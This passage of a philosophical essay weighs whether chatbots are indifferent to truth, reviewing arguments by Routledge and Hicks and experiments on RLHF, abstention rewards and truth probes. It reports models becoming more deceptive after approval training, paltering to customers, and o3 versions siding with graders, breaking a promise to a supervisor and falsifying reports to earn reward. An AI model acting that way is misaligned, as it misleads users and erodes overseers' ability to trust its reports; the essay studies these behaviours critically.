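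### Routledge's compass

Routledge (2025) defends chatbots on two grounds in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*. One is that chatbots may be biased but have no motive that threatens respect for truth. Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, reads Frankfurt as making a moral point about people who pursue some ulterior purpose without regard for truth. An actor rehearsing a script is also indifferent to whether the lines are true, but is hardly bullshitting.

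Hicks and his co-authors would reject this starting point, since they defined soft bullshit to cover people like Fania Pascal, who had no ulterior purpose. The actor is a harder case for them. Wyatt suggests that by "utterance" they presumably mean an assertion, which would exclude lines in a play but would also reopen Fisher's question of whether a chatbot asserts anything. The argument about motives does not depend on fine-tuning, so if it is sound, it also shows that a base model does not bullshit.

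Routledge also argues that a model can track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps us find geographic north. Similarly, a language model responds to patterns in text, and the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also completes a true sentence. He adds that the accuracy of this tracking depends on the quality of the training data and the fine-tuning.

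The Shakespeare example is weaker than the compass. "Juliet" would also be the most probable next word after "Marlowe wrote Romeo and", where it would complete a false sentence. Tracking requires the output to vary with the facts, and this word stays the same whichever playwright is named. The capital of Canada is a better example. If the government moved to Toronto, people would write about the move, and a model trained on the new text would answer "Toronto". A model trained before the move would keep answering "Ottawa" until somebody retrained it or connected it to a search engine. Retrieval therefore improves tracking even when it adds nothing Fisher would count as an assessment.

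A compass can also mislead because, as a reader pointed out beneath Routledge's article, it points to magnetic north and becomes more erratic closer to the geographic pole. Text also contains errors. In July 2025 Slater found that ChatGPT wrongly answered that the phrase "Beam us up, Scotty" never occurs in *Star Trek*, though it occurs in the animated series. Slater suggests that a source made the same mistake, or that the model overgeneralized a correct statement about the original series. Navigators correct for the known difference between magnetic and true north. Fine-tuning on accurate answers might be seen as a similar correction, but nobody has a comparable record of where the text is wrong.

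Hicks and his co-authors accept that ChatGPT tracks truth indirectly, but they claim it does so only incidentally. The comparison with a compass weakens that claim. A compass needle aligns with north indirectly but hardly incidentally, because people make compasses out of magnetised needles in order to find north. Likewise, whether a chatbot's accuracy is incidental depends on why people built it the way they did.

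### The argument from selection

In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that neither Fisher nor Gunkel and Coghlan fully answers the bullshit thesis on its own terms. To answer it himself, he distinguishes several accounts of what a function is. According to one, from Larry Wright (1973), the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of its being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function, because it is why animals have hearts.

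Hicks and his co-authors need something like this themselves when they argue that a process like artificial selection gave ChatGPT the goal of passing for a human speaker. But if selection can give ChatGPT a goal, then the goal depends on what developers select for, and an argument that the authors do not consider follows:

1. What a selection process favours in a system determines the system's function, and so whatever goals the system has.
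2. In training on checkable answers, developers favour correct answers.
3. A system trained in this way therefore has, at least on questions of that kind, the function of answering correctly.

Wright's formula fits this kind of training well. Each update makes the words of an answer more likely because the answer passed the test, so the weights have their current values partly because earlier versions of them produced correct answers. Even Slater lends some support to the second premise. He writes that reducing false output has been a high priority for big technology companies, though he does not think this changes what he and his co-authors concluded.

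*Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece in Wabash College's newspaper, The Bachelor, accepts the bullshit thesis but anticipates the simpler objection that the people who make the models surely care about truth, even if the models do not. The argument from selection does not need to assume this. A company that wants only to sell subscriptions may select for correct answers, just as a breeder who cares only about prize money breeds horses for speed if fast horses win the prizes.

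The weak point in this argument is what the training selects for. Philosophers who ground purposes in selection have long argued about whether a frog, which snaps at any small dark thing that moves, is after flies or dark specks. A common answer is flies, because only the specks that were food helped the frog's ancestors survive. This answer does not carry over neatly to language models. A frog gains nothing by swallowing a pellet, but a model gets the full reward for matching a misprint in the answer key, so strictly speaking, each update selects for agreement with the key.

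Truth affects training indirectly, because developers choose answer keys for being correct and fix mistakes when they find them. This may well be enough to make correctness part of the system's function, just as a thermometer with a badly printed scale still has the function of showing the temperature. This is more plausible for mathematics, where the answer keys are good, than for subjects where the answers are unsettled.

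The argument also applies to every other kind of training. If rewarding correct answers gives a model the function of being correct, then rewarding answers that people like gives it the function of being liked. RLHF could therefore support Hicks's thesis for a reason he does not give, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a case in which a model's claims followed the facts less closely after RLHF than before. Most chatbots have had both kinds of training and may have both functions.

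Hicks and his co-authors might answer that something can have a function without caring about it, as a thermometer shows the temperature without caring what it is. This is true, but they can't easily rely on it, because they move from ChatGPT's function of imitating people to an intention to deceive. If that step is allowed for imitation, it should be allowed for correctness. If they give it up, their remaining argument that ChatGPT itself may be a hard bullshitter is Dennett's intentional stance. On that approach, we attribute to a system the goal that best predicts its behaviour, and the goal of getting the answer right predicts a good deal about a model that has been trained to solve mathematics problems and usually solves them.

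## What experiments show about training, retrieval and truthfulness

An experiment can show whether a model aims at truth or at reward only if it includes cases where the two diverge, and few studies have built such cases. Most measure something simpler, such as how often a model is right or how closely its claims follow the information it has. Inferring a concern for truth from these measures of accuracy and truth-tracking requires a further argument.

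### Training for approval

The main experiment in *Machine Bullshit* takes place in a simulated shop. A customer who can see only prices asks an AI assistant for a product with a certain feature, such as 5G. The assistant has a table of the products' features. The researchers, most of them at Princeton, varied whether the table listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or left the entry blank. A second language model classified the assistant's claims. Each of the three conditions had 1,200 scenarios.

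The researchers ran Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, through these scenarios before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When the entry was blank, the model claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When the product lacked the feature, the model claimed it was present in 11.8% of cases before and 67.9% after. The statistical association between the table and the claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. This association directly measures truth-tracking without requiring a view on whether models have beliefs.

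The study's Bullshit Index does require one. It compares what a model claims with what it "believes":

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q))

The researchers measure belief by putting a statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and recording the probability *p* that it assigns to the statement being true. The claim is what the model asserts in its reply, either "true" or "false". μ₁ is the average *p* of the statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the share of claims that are "true". The quantity r is an ordinary correlation between belief and claim.

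Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts one statement from each pair and denies the other two, r is 0 and the index is 1. If it denies the first two and asserts the others, r is −1 and the index is 0, because a consistent liar, unlike Frankfurt's bullshitter, pays as much attention to the truth as an honest speaker.

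The index rose from 0.379 to 0.665 after RLHF. The rise is more informative than either value, because even a model that asserted every statement to which it assigned a probability above 0.5, and denied the rest, would score about 0.13 if its probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A yes-or-no claim cannot match a graded belief perfectly.

*Machine Bullshit* also counts rhetorical faults. In the shop, paltering, or misleading people with true statements, increased the most, and the harm each instance did to customers' choices nearly doubled. All the faults also increased, but by much less, in two further sets of tests, one with 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant and one on political topics. Human raters agreed very little about which replies had these faults, so the counts deserve less weight than the claims about product features.

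The RLHF in this experiment rewarded the satisfaction of customers who could not check what the assistant told them. Other kinds of RLHF do less damage. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to answer factual questions and included RLHF as a comparison. Under RLHF without search, wrong answers rose from 61.4% to 62.5% for one model and from 53.1% to 57.8% for the other. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF reduces some falsehoods, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

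### Whether the index helps the authors

*Machine Bullshit* treats models as having "effective" beliefs and intentions. Hicks, Humphries and Slater doubt that models have either, so they may not be able to use the paper's index as evidence.

If *p* really is a belief, the experiment shows that RLHF can make a model more indifferent to truth. But it also shows that the same model's claims depended a good deal on its beliefs before RLHF, which is a problem for Hicks and his co-authors, who hold that everything ChatGPT produces is bullshit. If *p* is only a tendency to answer multiple-choice questions in a certain way, the index measures whether two kinds of output agree. Poor agreement is bad for users, but it doesn't show that the model ignores what it believes. Hicks and his co-authors would then have to say that the model was a soft bullshitter both before and after RLHF, and the rise in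 the index would not affect their verdict.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, reaches a similar conclusion about RLHF without attributing beliefs to models. He calls an assertion bullshit when its effect on an audience, rather than the evidence for it, governs what is said. Human raters, he argues, prefer confident and complete answers and mark down "I don't know", so RLHF teaches the model to sound sure. In one of his examples, a chatbot says it is 3:47 PM in Tokyo, then admits when the user objects that it has no access to a clock.

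DeVilling offers an argument and some examples, not an experiment. He overstates his case when he says truth has no influence on the reward, since some raters know the facts or check them. His account does fit the simulated shop, where the customer sees a confident reply but not the table behind it. He attributes indifference to truth to the reward, so changing the reward should be able to reduce it.

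### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Rewarding correct answers encourages a model to guess if "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

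They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with confidence *c*, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when *c* is greater than *t*. Suppose a model is 60% confident that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. With no penalty, answering earns 0.6 on average and is clearly worthwhile. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, and answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The model does better to say that it does not know. (The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3. Even a penalty of 2 would make abstaining the better choice here.)

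This complicates the argument from selection, because training on checkable answers selects for correct answers only when the model can produce them, and otherwise selects for plausible guesses. Frankfurt thought that bullshit was unavoidable when circumstances require people to talk about things they do not know, and a test that gives no credit for declining to answer creates those circumstances.

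### Training models to abstain

Wei and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward. In one version, a correct answer earned +1 and anything else −1. In the other, which they call TruthRL, a correct answer earned +1, an admission of ignorance 0 and a mistake −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance only when the model is more than 50% confident. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average results on four sets of factual questions, without search.

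| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was the most accurate but also made the most false statements. TruthRL was about one percentage point less accurate but made fewer than half as many. Accuracy, which usually means the score on a test of facts, is therefore a poor guide to how often a model misleads its users.

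Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared training for approval with training for correctness. They trained copies of the same model, Qwen3-8B, with different rewards. For one copy, another language model rated the overall quality of each answer. For a second, a checker compared each answer with web pages and gave 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. In long answers, the share of false claims was 61.9% before training. It rose to 65.4% with the quality rating and fell to 37.5% with the check. On short questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 58.4% with the quality rating and to 27.6% with the check.

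Training added hardly any knowledge to the second copy. When Chen and colleagues made it answer every question in a set about obscure facts, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% for the original model. Its biographies averaged 13.6 claims instead of 30, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Training had mainly changed which claims the model made. This is a kind of truth-tracking that a bullshitter lacks, since he talks just as freely about what he doesn't know.

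Such training may still not amount to concern for truth. When Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, training produced very short, uninformative answers, which easily avoid contradiction. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that models avoided errors by including less information. A person who cared about the truth would want to convey it as well as avoid errors.

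More recent methods lose fewer answers. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for abstaining only when none of its sampled attempts at a question succeeds. Their measure of hallucination fell by 58–72%, while the models still answered 86–91% of questions on average. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model states its confidence, and part of the reward depends on the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 on average if it states 60%, but 0.40 if it claims to be certain. Rewarding accurate statements of confidence addresses DeVilling's point that good internal probabilities do not help a user who reads only "The answer is X".

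### Siding with the grader

All of these rewards depend on somebody's judgment of what is correct, so a model could learn to satisfy the judge rather than to be right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to distinguish these. They changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too.

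Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. A model that serves users should adopt the style users prefer, and one that seeks reward should adopt the grader's.

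Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The results changed much less when neither party to the conflict was the grader.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. They gave one copy documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, and gave a second copy documents that reversed this. With a late version of o3, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. With an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Another test, in which the model could succeed only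 by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

Of the experiments discussed here, this one bears most directly on concern for truth, and it favours Hicks and his co-authors. Someone who is honest only when an examiner rewards honesty is using the truth for another purpose, much as Frankfurt's orator uses American history. The tendency also grew during reinforcement learning, the part of training that "ChatGPT is bullshit" leaves out and that critics can most easily cite against the paper.

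This evidence has limits. The versions of o3 had no safety training and were not the model OpenAI released. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The honesty tests covered promises and reports in the middle of a task, whereas the dispute about bullshit is mostly about plain factual answers. A more relevant test would teach a model that graders accept "Toronto" as the capital of Canada, without changing its view of what the capital is, and then have a user ask for the capital.

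### Answers with and without search

Wei and colleagues also tested their models with and without retrieved documents. Averaged over the four sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers rose from 22.7% to 38.6% with the documents, and its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%.

Adding documents to Llama 3.1 8B's input raised its correct answers from 32.1% to 37.7%, but also raised its wrong answers slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%. The model declined fewer questions, and some of the additional answers were wrong. On questions that require several linked facts, its errors increased from 64.7% to 73.0%. After TruthRL training, documents raised its correct answers from 31.0% to 44.4% and lowered its errors from 20.5% to 18.8%. Retrieval supplied facts, and training affected whether the model answered when the facts were insufficient.

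Kalai and colleagues anticipated this result. They argue that search is not a complete solution, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search doesn't settle the question. Search also doesn't help with mistakes that don't come from missing information. For example, DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

Wei and colleagues' two models are small and date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026. The comparison also measures only accuracy. It scores each answer against a reference answer, not the retrieved documents, so an answer counts as wrong whether the model misread a good source or faithfully repeated a bad one. The difference between these errors matters on Fisher's definition, which allows for bad sources but not unchecked answers. To tell them apart, researchers would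 have to compare each sentence of an answer with the passage it relies on.

### Looking inside the model

If researchers could read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, they could compare those beliefs with its claims instead of relying on multiple-choice questions. The usual tool is a probe, a small program that learns to predict from this activity whether the sentence the model is processing is true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b and found that neither reliably detected truth.

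The first kind of probe was trained on sentences labelled true or false. It was right about 82% of the time on scientific facts, a topic missing from its training. Inserting "not" into such sentences reduced its accuracy to about 40%, which is worse than guessing. The second kind needs no labels and looks for a pattern that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. These probes met that condition easily, mostly by detecting which sentence contained the negation, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

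Better training data might solve those problems, but Levinstein and Herrmann have two further objections. The first is that a probe may detect whether people commonly believe a sentence, or whether it resembles a textbook, rather than whether it is true. These properties will largely coincide with truth on any list of sentences that researchers can label with confidence. Hicks and his co-authors hold that language models follow what people write and not how things are, so a probe that cannot separate the two cannot settle whether the bullshit thesis is right.

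They also object that a system may contain information it doesn't act on. They imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts and buys shares according to his own beliefs. The same doubt applies to the Bullshit Index, because a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may reveal information that plays no part in what it tells a customer.

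Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether models have beliefs, which they regard as a largely empirical question. A model trained only to predict words might do better by keeping track of what is true, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs to know which companies will do well. Goldstein and Levinstein develop this argument in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They reject the arguments that a model cannot represent the world because it learned only to predict words, or because memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything it does. If they are right, Hicks and his co-authors cannot rule out truth-tracking by pointing to next-word prediction. But a model can represent the world accurately and still not care about telling the truth, as a competent liar does.

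Even a perfect truth probe would miss some of what Frankfurt meant by bullshit. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some open models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Paltering, the fault that increased most in the simulated shop, is this kind of deception.

The best answer to the worry about the uncle is to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues describe research by Anthropic that did this with Claude Fable 5. The model's internal activity differed between tasks that were easy to cheat on and tasks that were not. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, so it had been using that representation. To get a similar result for truth, researchers would have to find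 a state that stands for "true" rather than "widely believed", alter it, and see the model's assertions change as a result.
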